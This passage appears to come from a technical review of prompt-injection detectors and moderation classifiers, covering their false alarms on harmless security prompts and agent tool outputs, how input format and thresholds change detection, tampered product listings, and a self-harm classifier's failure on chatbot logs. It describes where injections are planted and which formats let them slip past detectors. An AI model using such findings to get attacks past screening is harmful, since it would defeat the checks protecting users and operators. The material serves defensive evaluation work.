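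Sentences built around trigger words may not resemble what people actually type, so Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from three public collections. They selected the prompts by topic, including security, system prompts and how language models behave, without looking at any detector's scores. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 from the combined set. The first judged 197 of them clearly harmless, and the second, working blind, disagreed about only one, so wrong labels can't explain much of the results that follow.

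DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the outside prompts and 48.1% of the prompts written to provoke false alarms, compared with 1.2% of familiar harmless text. DistilBERT flagged 46.1% and 48.4% of the prompts, respectively. The baseline flagged more of the outside prompts (46.2%) than of those written to provoke false alarms (33.2%).

Shire and Kim's very crude detector, a list of keywords and patterns typical of attacks, helps explain these numbers. On familiar text it caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Yet it flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts, evidently because harmless discussions of attacks often use the same vocabulary. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

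Sentence form also affected how often DeBERTa flagged outside prompts. It flagged 59.1% of those that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged far more prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations (37.0%), than from OpenAssistant (18.3%) or Dolly (4.7%). The harmless training data included reworded prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS. When Shire and Kim controlled for sentence form, the source still had a smaller effect of its own. With only three collections, though, this could reflect what LMSYS users write about as much as whether the detector had trained on similar text.

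Shire and Kim could inspect word weights only for the baseline, so they present reliance on surface cues as a hypothesis for the two encoders. An experiment by Akinrele and Gowda makes it more plausible. They tested detectors on a mixture of injections and NotInject prompts, and a word-frequency model did best, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts) of 0.81. When they added features that mark typical attack phrases, macro-F1 on familiar text rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but on the NotInject mixture it fell to 0.62, and AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The added features helped only where harmless texts did not contain those phrases. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a related problem in language models trained to resist injections, whose accuracy dropped by up to 40% on topics outside the defence training data.

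Over-blocking at this level isn't universal. Shire and Kim also ran four released detectors at their default thresholds:

| Released detector | Type | Outside prompts flagged | Authored prompts flagged | Attacks caught, main test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Injection | 8.3% | 41.0% | 85.8% |
| DeBERTa-PI | Injection | 82.5% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Broader safety | 10.2% | 22.3% | 36.9% |
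| Llama Guard 3-1B | Broader safety | 23.7% | 9.7% | 42.0% |

They suggest that specialised training on injections makes over-blocking worse. The averages over all 1,472 prompts fit that, but ProtectAI's detector, which specialises in injections, had the lowest rate of any detector on the outside prompts. Training data may matter more than specialisation.

### The same prompt in a different format

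Shire and Kim presented each of 333 harmless prompts and 333 attacks in three formats: wrapped in JSON, a structured format that software tools often use to return data; surrounded by other text; and preceded by an official-looking line, like the opening of a system prompt. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the harmless prompts in JSON, 79.6% of those surrounded by other text and 91.8% of those with the official-looking line, or 81.1% overall. DistilBERT flagged 78.3% overall and the baseline 79.2%.

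These harmless prompts came from the security set, however, and DeBERTa had already flagged 38.3% of that set in its original format. If the 333 prompts are typical of that set, the new formats added about 43 points to reach 81%. The experiment also doesn't cover ordinary questions in these formats, so a JSON record about a delivery date might not trigger a false alarm. The result for the official-looking opening needs the most caution, because that opening can make a borderline prompt more like an injection.

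*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares formats more cleanly by presenting the same web pages as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format) and as the accessibility tree that screen readers use. Detection fell by about 14 to 16 points on Markdown, although the whole injection was still there. Of the attacks that one model, GPT-OSS, detected, it flagged 18.5% in only one of the three formats. A developer who changes how an agent reads web pages should therefore retest the detector even if the pages stay the same. False alarms on JSON also occur outside constructed tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, some detectors flagged most harmless tool outputs, while others flagged none.

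### Searching for a better threshold

Shire and Kim tested whether a threshold of 0.5 was too low for security prompts by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 for each detector and each of the five seeds. At every step, they recorded F1 on familiar text and the false-positive rate on the 872 outside prompts. They looked for a threshold with an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

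No threshold met both requirements for any detector or seed, even though neither requirement is strict. A detector with no false alarms on familiar text could miss 9.5% of attacks and still have an F1 of 0.95, and blocking one in ten legitimate requests on a subject would be unacceptable in most products.

| Detector | Thresholds chosen on validation data | False-positive rate at those thresholds | Lowest rate with F1 ≥ 0.95 | Lowest rate, range across seeds |
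|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.010–0.904 | 32.8% | 22.6% | 15.0–31.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112–0.664 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 12.3–38.8% |
| Baseline | 0.518 | 45.1% | 24.1% | None |

The 22.6% for DeBERTa is the average of the minimums from five seeds. The best single run, of a DistilBERT detector, reached 12.3%. All these minimums are optimistic because finding them requires the test labels.

The search gained so little because most scores were near 0 or 1. One of the DeBERTa detectors gave 32.1% of the 1,472 harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore reduces the share of flagged prompts only from about 37% to 32%. DeBERTa's F1 on familiar text also barely changed between seeds, even though its thresholds varied widely, because few texts have scores in the range where the thresholds differ.

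Raising the threshold above 0.9 removes some false alarms, but many attacks score in the same range as the harmless prompts, and F1 falls below 0.95 before false alarms drop to an acceptable level. If the sweep used the same steps of 0.002 as the original tuning, it tested no thresholds between 0.998 and 1. A finer search there might find a somewhat better compromise between false alarms and missed attacks, since Jacob and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring PromptGuard's false positives down to about 1%.

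Shire and Kim also tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw output by a constant before converting it into a probability. This roughly halved the gap between DeBERTa's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy on familiar text. The false-positive rate on the security prompts stayed at 38.3%, because dividing by a positive constant can't move a score across the 0.5 cutoff.

### Adding harmless examples to the training data

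If the detectors have learned that security language means an attack, harmless examples with the same language should weaken the association. Shire and Kim retrained both encoders with 419 such examples added. The examples were similar in style to the authored test prompts but shared no text with them.

| Measure | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
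| Authored prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Outside prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on familiar text | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on new domains | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The false alarms on authored prompts almost disappeared. On outside prompts, DeBERTa didn't improve, and DistilBERT's seven-point drop in false alarms could be due to variation between seeds. More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because runs with 100, 200, 300 and 419 additions showed no trend on the outside prompts. The encoders seem to have learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt. If Shire and Kim had tested only on authored prompts, they would have concluded that a few hundred examples solve the problem. F1 on new domains also fell a little.

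In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a word-frequency detector on two collections of injections, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts. After they added part of NotInject to the training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the part they had held back. Raising the threshold worked much less well, because when the false-positive rate fell to about 5%, the detector caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA. However, the held-back prompts came from the same small dataset as the added examples, so the improvement from extra training may not hold for other prompts.

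Li and Liu tried to avoid training on their own test set. They ran each token in the vocabulary through their detector separately, noted which ones it classified as attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around those tokens. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject. But GPT-4o-mini had written NotInject in much the same way, so the improvement may not extend to prompts from real users.

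Shire and Kim leave open whether harmless examples from outside sources would work better. A developer could test this by adding LMSYS prompts to the training data and measuring false alarms on OpenAssistant, then swapping the two collections. If the detector raised fewer false alarms on the collection left out of training, collecting real prompts would be worth the effort. If the improvement appeared only on the collection used in training, every new source of users might need its own examples.

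### What the rates mean for an actual product

Shire and Kim tested only single-turn English prompts. All the attacks in the domain tests came from one generator, so attacks written by people or by another model might be easier or harder to catch.

The stress tests also don't measure how many queries a product would block in normal use, which depends on how often its users write about security. Suppose DeBERTa flags 1.2% of ordinary harmless queries and 31.4% of harmless queries about security, as it did in these tests. If 1% of a clothing shop's harmless queries resemble the security prompts, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.5%, which the shop would hardly notice. At a software company where the share is 10%, the rate is about 4.2%, and roughly three quarters of the harmless queries blocked are about security.

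## Injection detectors on shop and airline data

In their JSON test, Shire and Kim wrapped prompts about security in a format that software tools use. An AI agent usually reads more routine text from its tools, such as an order record, a list of flights or a payment confirmation. The agent works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that look something up or change something, and it adds each output to its context before choosing the next step. Developers can use a detector to screen every output before it enters the context. If the detector flags an output, the software drops it, or stops the task and asks a person.

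In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu ran fifteen released detectors on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks and prompted two general language models to judge the same outputs.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

Both benchmarks come with a correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment without a language model and saved each output in the form an agent would receive. Liu planted no attacks, so every output is harmless and needs no labeling. This method also avoids the randomness of a live agent, which may call the wrong tool or stop early.

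AgentDojo, the first benchmark, has 97 tasks involving an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack messages. Replaying them gave 339 outputs in YAML, a format that lists labelled fields line by line. The second, tau-bench, simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and its 675 tasks gave 1,533 outputs in JSON. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, the retailer's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. With so few products, many of the 1,533 outputs probably look alike.

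Liu obtained malicious outputs by putting published attack texts into the environment and running the same calls again. An output counts as injected if it differs from what the same call returned in the clean environment. Liu also tried a simpler method, searching for the exact attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long passages across lines. The search therefore labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless, which would have made correct detections count as false alarms.

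AgentDojo has built-in places for attacks. Tau-bench has none, so Liu put the attacks in product names, which sellers on a marketplace write themselves. All the tau-bench attacks are in the shop's data, so the airline data counts only toward the false-positive rates. Liu doesn't report separate results for the shop and the airline.

### False alarms and blocked tasks

A false alarm on one tool output can make the user's whole task fail, so Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The table gives results for ten of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" is a mixture of web pages, business emails and READMEs (the introductory pages of software projects).

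| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | tau-bench outputs flagged | tau-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
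| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but it would have blocked four in five tau-bench tasks. Testing it on such text would have given a developer little warning of this. Qualifire Sentinel flagged nearly a fifth of ordinary text but hardly any tool output. The flagged outputs don't contain instructions that might explain the mistake. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a typical one, a short notice that a password has been updated.

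False alarms add up over the n outputs of a task as they do over the windows of a long document. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, estimates the share of tasks blocked, where p is the false-alarm rate per output. For ProtectAI v2, the formula gives 71% on AgentDojo, which has about 3.5 outputs per task, close to the observed 69.1%. On Tau-bench, which has about 2.3 outputs per task, it gives 92%, well above the observed 80.3%. Tau-bench tasks differ in length, and the false alarms probably cluster on certain kinds of record, so some tasks have several while others have none. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per output would block almost one in ten tasks if each task had ten outputs.

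Detectors that raised many false alarms on one benchmark tended to do so on the other. Liu measured this with Kendall's tau (unrelated to tau-bench), which is based on how many pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both benchmarks. It is 1 if every pair does and 0 if half do. For false-positive rates it was 0.67, which means about five pairs in six ranked in the same order.

Liu concludes that a detector's false-positive behaviour on tool outputs is stable, which holds for the ranking of detectors but much less for their rates. From AgentDojo to tau-bench, Prompt Guard 1's false-positive rate fell from 31.9% to 4.8%, while Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%. A company could use the AgentDojo figures to rule out the worst detectors, but not to predict how many of its customers' requests would fail.

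Replay gives only an approximate count of failed tasks, because a live agent might manage without a dropped output, or might make extra calls and trigger more false alarms. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested defences with live agents on 60 tasks, 20 of them in a shopping environment, where a task takes 9.3 steps on average. With ProtectAI's detector or PIGuard in place, the agents completed almost no tasks. That is worse than in the replays, partly because each task requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction from a tool output, such as a request to log in before checking out.

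The records in tau-bench are mostly data and contain few instructions for the agent, so a near-zero false-positive rate there doesn't show that a detector would let a legitimate instruction through. Prompt Guard 2 had few false alarms in Liu's replays, but Li and colleagues list it among the defences that gave too little protection against attacks.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

Liu fitted a separate 1% threshold for each detector on each benchmark, so the results don't show whether a detector could use the same threshold on every benchmark. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains injections hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

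| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | tau-bench (shop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

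The detectors' ranking on one benchmark barely matched their ranking on another. Kendall's tau for the fifteen detectors was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and tau-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench. None differs significantly from zero, although a test with only fifteen detectors could easily miss a moderate correlation. The detector that ranked first on BIPIA missed 98% of the AgentDojo injections.

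PIGuard gives the same scores as InjecGuard, the detector that Li and Liu built to reduce over-blocking. On AgentDojo, PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injected outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the comparison. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught almost none of the injected outputs.

Even the 73.1% figure overstates performance, because the comparison leaves out the harmless versions of the outputs that the attacks changed. The attacks changed 144 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs, and Liu used only the other 195 as harmless examples. The published rates imply that PIGuard flagged about 61 of the 144 (42%) before they contained any attack. More than half of its detections at the default threshold may therefore have had nothing to do with the injected text. By the same calculation, ProtectAI v2 flagged 44% of the 144 without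 an attack, compared with 58.6% with one.

The small number of harmless outputs also makes the 1% threshold unstable. Liu lists 585, but these are the same 195 outputs repeated for each of three kinds of attack. The 1% limit allows only one of the 195 to score above the threshold, so one or two unusual outputs can decide a detector's result. For the Llama judge, the 95% interval around 55.3% runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's interval ends at 4.4%, so the small sample doesn't explain its failure on AgentDojo.

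Unlike the released detectors, the two judges saw the user's request along with the tool output, and they were asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Llama-3.1-8B can't have memorised AgentDojo, since its training data ended six months before the benchmark appeared. Both judges beat most of the dedicated detectors on AgentDojo but did worse than the best. On harmless tau-bench outputs, they had false-positive rates of 4.4% and 5.4%, high enough for each judge to block more than 9% of tasks.

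Adding the request as an extra input raised the false-positive rate of Sheltron, a small classifier, from 4.4% to 69.7% on tau-bench. The developers don't document this use, and the classifier may not have been trained on such inputs.

Detectors rank differently across benchmarks partly because the attackers' goals differ. All the AgentDojo injections tell the model to take an action, whereas some in BIPIA only ask it to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those unrelated tasks and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%. No other detector or judge that Liu tested on them caught more than 20%.

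### What the detectors had seen in training

A detector might do well on a benchmark because its training data included the same texts. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published information for an outsider to check this. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 of every harmless BIPIA text. The search finds exact copies but not paraphrases, so the true overlap could be larger.

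PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (whole emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks). BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table covers only test-half attacks, and including the training half raises it only to 97.9%, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised the attacks. It had learned to detect similar attacks in the same kinds of email and table. Fomin's probes also did well in this easy case, before Fomin left whole datasets out of training.

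The attacks in tau-bench come from InjecAgent, a collection of 62 instructions. PIGuard's training data includes 53 of these, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard was no better at detecting the attacks it had seen in training. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that having seen an attack's wording doesn't help when the surrounding text is new. The comparison rules out a large benefit from familiar wording but not a small one, because nine attacks are few and may happen to be easier than the rest. The results for Horizon-Labs also fit the conclusion. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it caught the most injections on both agent benchmarks, even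 though Liu found no attack from any of the benchmarks in the five relevant sources.

Other detectors fit this pattern less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2, whose developers report no such training, caught 69.4%. Prismor was trained on ordinary prompts and did well on AgentDojo, which Liu attributes to AgentDojo's attacks being worded much like direct injections typed by a user. So the wording of the attack matters as well as the form of the text around it. Liu compared finished products that differ in size, architecture and training data. Training one architecture several times on the same attacks, with different surrounding text each time, would isolate the effect of form much better.

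### Removing markup

If the form of the input causes false alarms, changing it before detection might prevent them. Liu tested this without retraining the detectors. After Liu removed the HTML tables, badges and links that fill many READMEs, PIGuard flagged 5.6% of harmless READMEs instead of 24.6%, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% instead of 9.8%. On AgentDojo outputs, Liu removed the YAML field labels and left only the values. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold stayed at about 74%.

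Removing the labels is a large improvement with no drawback for a developer who has to keep the default threshold. It helped little when the threshold was reset to a stricter 1% false-positive rate, where PIGuard caught 3.0% of the injections instead of 2.1%, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2% instead of 0.5%. Many harmless outputs now scored below 0.5, but about 13 of the 195 still scored above it, and the highest of those outscored almost every attack.

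Sheltron shows the same pattern, but the fix is to correct a marker in its input that identifies the text's source. Marking tau-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced the false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. At a fixed 1% false-positive rate, the correct marker made little difference on tau-bench (95.2% of injections caught with it, 92.3% without) and lowered detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%.

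Simpler text doesn't always reduce false alarms, either. *BrowseSafe++* reports false-positive rates for the same harmless web pages in different formats. GPT-5.4 nano flagged 48.4% of them as HTML and 28.8% as Markdown. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on the benchmark's own pages, flagged fewer as HTML (1.4%) than as Markdown (7.4%). GPT-6 Astra's rate varied only between 13.8% and 15.1% across formats. A developer who strips markup has to measure how it affects their particular detector on both attacks and harmless text.

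### Manipulated product listings

Shops may also need to screen the titles and descriptions that sellers write for the catalogue. Some recommender systems, which choose the items a customer sees, now use language models to read this text, so sellers have a reason to tamper with it. This tampering is in one respect harder to detect than injections, because honest product text is also meant to sell.

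In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) built a detector that stores part of what it learns as written rules. A language model first drafts a few rules about what manipulated text looks like. During training, the detector receives pairs of texts, one original and one manipulated, and must pick the manipulated one. After three mistakes, a stronger model compares the texts in those pairs and revises the rules. The model is told to refine or narrow existing rules before adding new ones. Picking the wrong text means both missing a manipulation and raising a false alarm, so the revision addresses both errors.

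The detector checks one text at a time. It retrieves the three stored examples whose embeddings are most similar to the text's and gives them to a language model along with the rules and the text. The model answers yes or no and explains its answer. A developer can read and correct the rules, but can't make the detector stricter by moving a threshold, because the detector doesn't output a score.

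Yang and colleagues evaluated the detector on Amazon data about musical instruments and Yelp data about businesses. They trained it on 70% of the examples in each collection and tested it on the rest.

| Detector | Amazon: detection rate | Amazon: false-positive rate | Yelp: detection rate | Yelp: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, instruction only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
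| With random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| With similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| With the initial rules, never revised | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. Its threshold kept false alarms at about 1% as intended, but it caught almost nothing. GuardAgent clearly outperformed the unrevised rules on both collections, although it still missed about a third of the manipulated names on Yelp. The accuracy figures Yang and colleagues report imply that about half the test texts were manipulated, a much higher share than in a real catalogue. If 1% of 10,000 Amazon listings were manipulated, these rates would produce 88 correct flags and 297 false ones.

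No test held out a product category or a language. The Amazon collection covers a single category, and Yang and colleagues never trained on one collection and tested on the other. When they trained GuardAgent on six types of attack and tested it on a seventh, it caught every example with a negligible false-positive rate. But the products were familiar, so this result is little evidence of how often GuardAgent would wrongly flag honest listings for unfamiliar products.

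A shop that enters a new category has no similar examples to look up, and another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much detection might drop as a result. Without the stored examples, detection fell from 88% to 81% on Amazon and from 68% to 54% on Yelp, while false positives hardly changed. The rules still came from the same category, so the loss in a new one could be larger.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler detector across datasets in *GEO-Bench* by prompting Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether a description was trying to influence a ranking system. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the unmanipulated descriptions in four datasets, then applied it to the fifth, leaving out each dataset in turn. The false-positive rate on the left-out dataset averaged 10.4%, about twice the target.

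The rates behind that average varied widely. The judge flagged 43% of the originals in one left-out dataset, 6.0% and 2.5% in two others, and none in the remaining two. The 43% is 13 of 30 descriptions, so the exact rate is uncertain. All 30 describe products, but three of the other datasets also contain product descriptions, and the judge flagged no more than 6.0% in any of them. Tuning the threshold on all five datasets pooled together only reduced the 43% to 37%, because the largest dataset, where the judge gave low scores, dominated the choice of threshold.

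Nimase and colleagues also tried a keyword filter, which has no threshold to tune. It flagged at most 4% of the originals in each of the four product datasets, but 20% in the fifth dataset, which mixes products with news, debate articles and other web text.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, found steadier false-positive rates. Their detector combines a language-model judge, which rates how strongly a text is written to persuade, with two simpler checks, one of them a perplexity filter. They set the thresholds on validation data, aiming for at most 1% false positives, then kept them fixed. On new queries, the detector flagged 1.4% of honest listings from six Amazon categories and 0.4% of honest web passages.

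The detection rate varied much more. For the two kinds of attack tested, it was 97.5% and 100% on Amazon but 50.0% and 77.1% on web text. All the categories had appeared in the validation data, so this isn't a test on an unfamiliar category either.

Yu and colleagues then applied the frozen thresholds to a separate collection of product descriptions. The detector flagged only one of 429 honest descriptions (0.23%), but it caught just 8% to 40% of the manipulated texts, depending on which model had produced them. A shop that tracked only complaints from honest sellers would not have noticed the missed texts. The perplexity threshold of 20,000 was far too high for this collection, where about 8,757 would have given a 1% false-positive rate. With a refitted threshold, the detector would have caught 23% to 63% of the manipulated texts.

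## Moderation classifiers moved to a new product or a new policy

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) describe how they trained IBM's self-harm detector on Reddit posts and then ran it on chatbot conversations, which can be about anything. Like the detector of Yu and colleagues, it missed far more of the texts it was built to find when it was used on new data.

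### From Reddit posts to chatbot logs

The detector is meant to flag text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, whether a user or a language model wrote it. BERT, a pretrained encoder, turned each text into vectors, and a small convolutional network classified them. The data consisted of 40,000 posts from two Reddit forums, with 80% used for training and the rest for validation and testing. The forum alone determined each post's label, as the source did in many of Fomin's datasets. Posts from SuicideWatch counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless.

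Zhang and Ren then tested the detector on 20,000 texts from IBM's internal chatbot logs and on about 6,000 entries that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. Each entry has a context, a question and an answer. Five annotators labelled both collections, and Zhang and Ren kept only the texts on which all five agreed. Real traffic is probably harder to classify because it includes the ambiguous cases they removed.

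| Texts | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit test posts | 1.77% | 96.0% | 98.1% |
| Chatbot logs | 0.37% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| InstructLab contexts | 0.87% | 0% | 0% |
| InstructLab questions | 0.62% | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| InstructLab answers | 1.15% | 62.5% | 12.7% |

Zhang and Ren write that a high level of "false refusal" made the detector almost unusable. The share of flags that were wrong rose from about 2% on Reddit to 70% on the logs, even though the false-positive rate was lower on every new collection than on Reddit.

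That increase is weak evidence that the detector got worse, because self-harm is much rarer in the logs. The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 texts were about self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them and flagged 74 harmless texts. If it had kept its Reddit error rates, it would have caught about 85 and flagged about 352 harmless texts, for a precision of 20%, lower than the measured 30%. The detector did get worse at catching self-harm, missing 57 of the 89 texts that five people had unanimously labeled as self-harm.

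The false-positive rate and the detection rate fell together, as they would if most scores had dropped while the threshold stayed the same. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some of the missed texts, but Zhang and Ren don't report an AUROC, so we can't tell how many.

### Two explanations and a repair

Zhang and Ren had two hypotheses about the cause. One was that machine-written text differs from human text even when it means the same thing. The other was that chatbot conversations cover far more subjects than the two forums did.

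To test the effect of machine writing, Zhang and Ren had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the results. Detection fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. More than 98% of the pairs of original and rewritten posts had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which Zhang and Ren take as proof that the meaning stayed the same.

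That proof is weak. In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten post omits the passage where the writer describes feeling alone, and the detector no longer flags it, yet the similarity score is still 0.91. Some of the drop may therefore come from lost content rather than machine phrasing. Even if machine phrasing caused the whole 26-point drop, that is less than half of the 60 points lost on the logs, which also contain prompts that people wrote.

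Zhang and Ren tested the other hypothesis with the same change that repaired the detector. They ran the original detector over the logs, and annotators sorted the flagged texts into correct flags and false alarms. They then used some of the false alarms as a third training class, "neutral", alongside self-harm and the teenagers' posts. The new detector chooses among the three classes, and the program then merges the two harmless ones. On the 20,000 log texts, the new detector caught 83 of the 89 self-harm texts and flagged 18 harmless ones, which raised precision to 82.2%.

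They also trained a version without the teenagers' posts, using only self-harm posts from Reddit and false alarms from the logs. It caught 85 of the 89 and flagged 28 harmless texts. Taken literally, this means replacing the harmless examples was enough to raise detection from 36% to 96%. That would be surprising, because a detector trained this way could separate its two classes just by telling Reddit posts from chatbot text, and it would then miss self-harm in the logs. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who describe IBM's whole filtering system in *OneShield*, report that the three-class detector's self-harm examples also included confirmed cases from the logs. If the two-class version used them too, they may account for much of the gain, and the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of a wider range of subjects.

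The new training examples came from the same logs as the 20,000 test texts, and neither paper states that the two were kept apart. Even if they were, success on these logs wouldn't show that the detector would work on the next product. The InstructLab entries are a more independent check. On the questions, the three-class detector halved the false-positive rate to 0.32% and caught every self-harm text, though there were only about eight. The results for the answers before and after the repair aren't comparable, because the published rates imply about 16 self-harm answers in the first test and about six in the second.

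On two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the repaired detectors had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren blame the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and, in their view, wrong labels. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for ways to encourage a spouse's extreme weight gain as self-harm. They call this an error, but a company with a broader definition of self-harm might want to keep the label. In that case the disagreement is about policy, and retraining on more varied text won't resolve it.

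### Why one score can't serve two policies

More examples can teach a detector new vocabulary, because the correct labels stay the same, but a detector that sees only the text can't learn from them which of two policies applies.

Suppose that a shop for teenagers and a wine merchant use the same detector, and consider two questions:

- A: "Which red wine goes with lamb?"
- B: "How do I treat a blister from new shoes?"

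The teenagers' shop has to block A because it concerns alcohol, but it allows B. The wine merchant routinely answers A but has to block B, because it has forbidden its assistant to give medical advice. Suppose the detector scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.4.

| Threshold | Questions flagged | Teenagers' shop | Wine merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A and B | Blocks B wrongly | Blocks A wrongly |
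| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | A | Both correct | Both wrong |
| Above 0.7 | Neither | Misses A | Misses B |

Each company may set its own threshold. A threshold of 0.5 works for the shop, but none works for the merchant. No single score s could work for both, because the shop needs s(A) > s(B) and the merchant needs s(B) > s(A). Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores can't fix this either. On this pair, the detector's AUROC is 1 under the shop's policy and 0 under the merchant's.

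The argument extends to any number of texts. Every text that scores above a higher threshold also scores above a lower one, so two thresholds on a single score cannot exactly reproduce the policies of two companies that each block something the other allows. If one company is only stricter than the other, they can share a score, provided that it ranks the texts correctly.

One solution is to use several scores. OneShield has separate detectors for categories such as health advice, self-harm, hateful language and personal data, and a component called the policy manager determines how the system responds to their outputs. The wine merchant could act on the health-advice detector and the teenagers' shop could ignore it. Policies can also combine detectors, as in DeLuca and colleagues' example of a policy that allows people's names and mildly offensive language but blocks a sentence that contains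 both a name and any detected hate. This works for distinctions that one of the detectors already measures, but someone would have to build an alcohol detector before the teenagers' shop could use the system.

### Guard models that receive the policy as text

The other solution is to give the detector the policy along with the text. The score becomes s(x, P), where x is the text and P is the policy, so question A can score high under one policy and low under another. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples.

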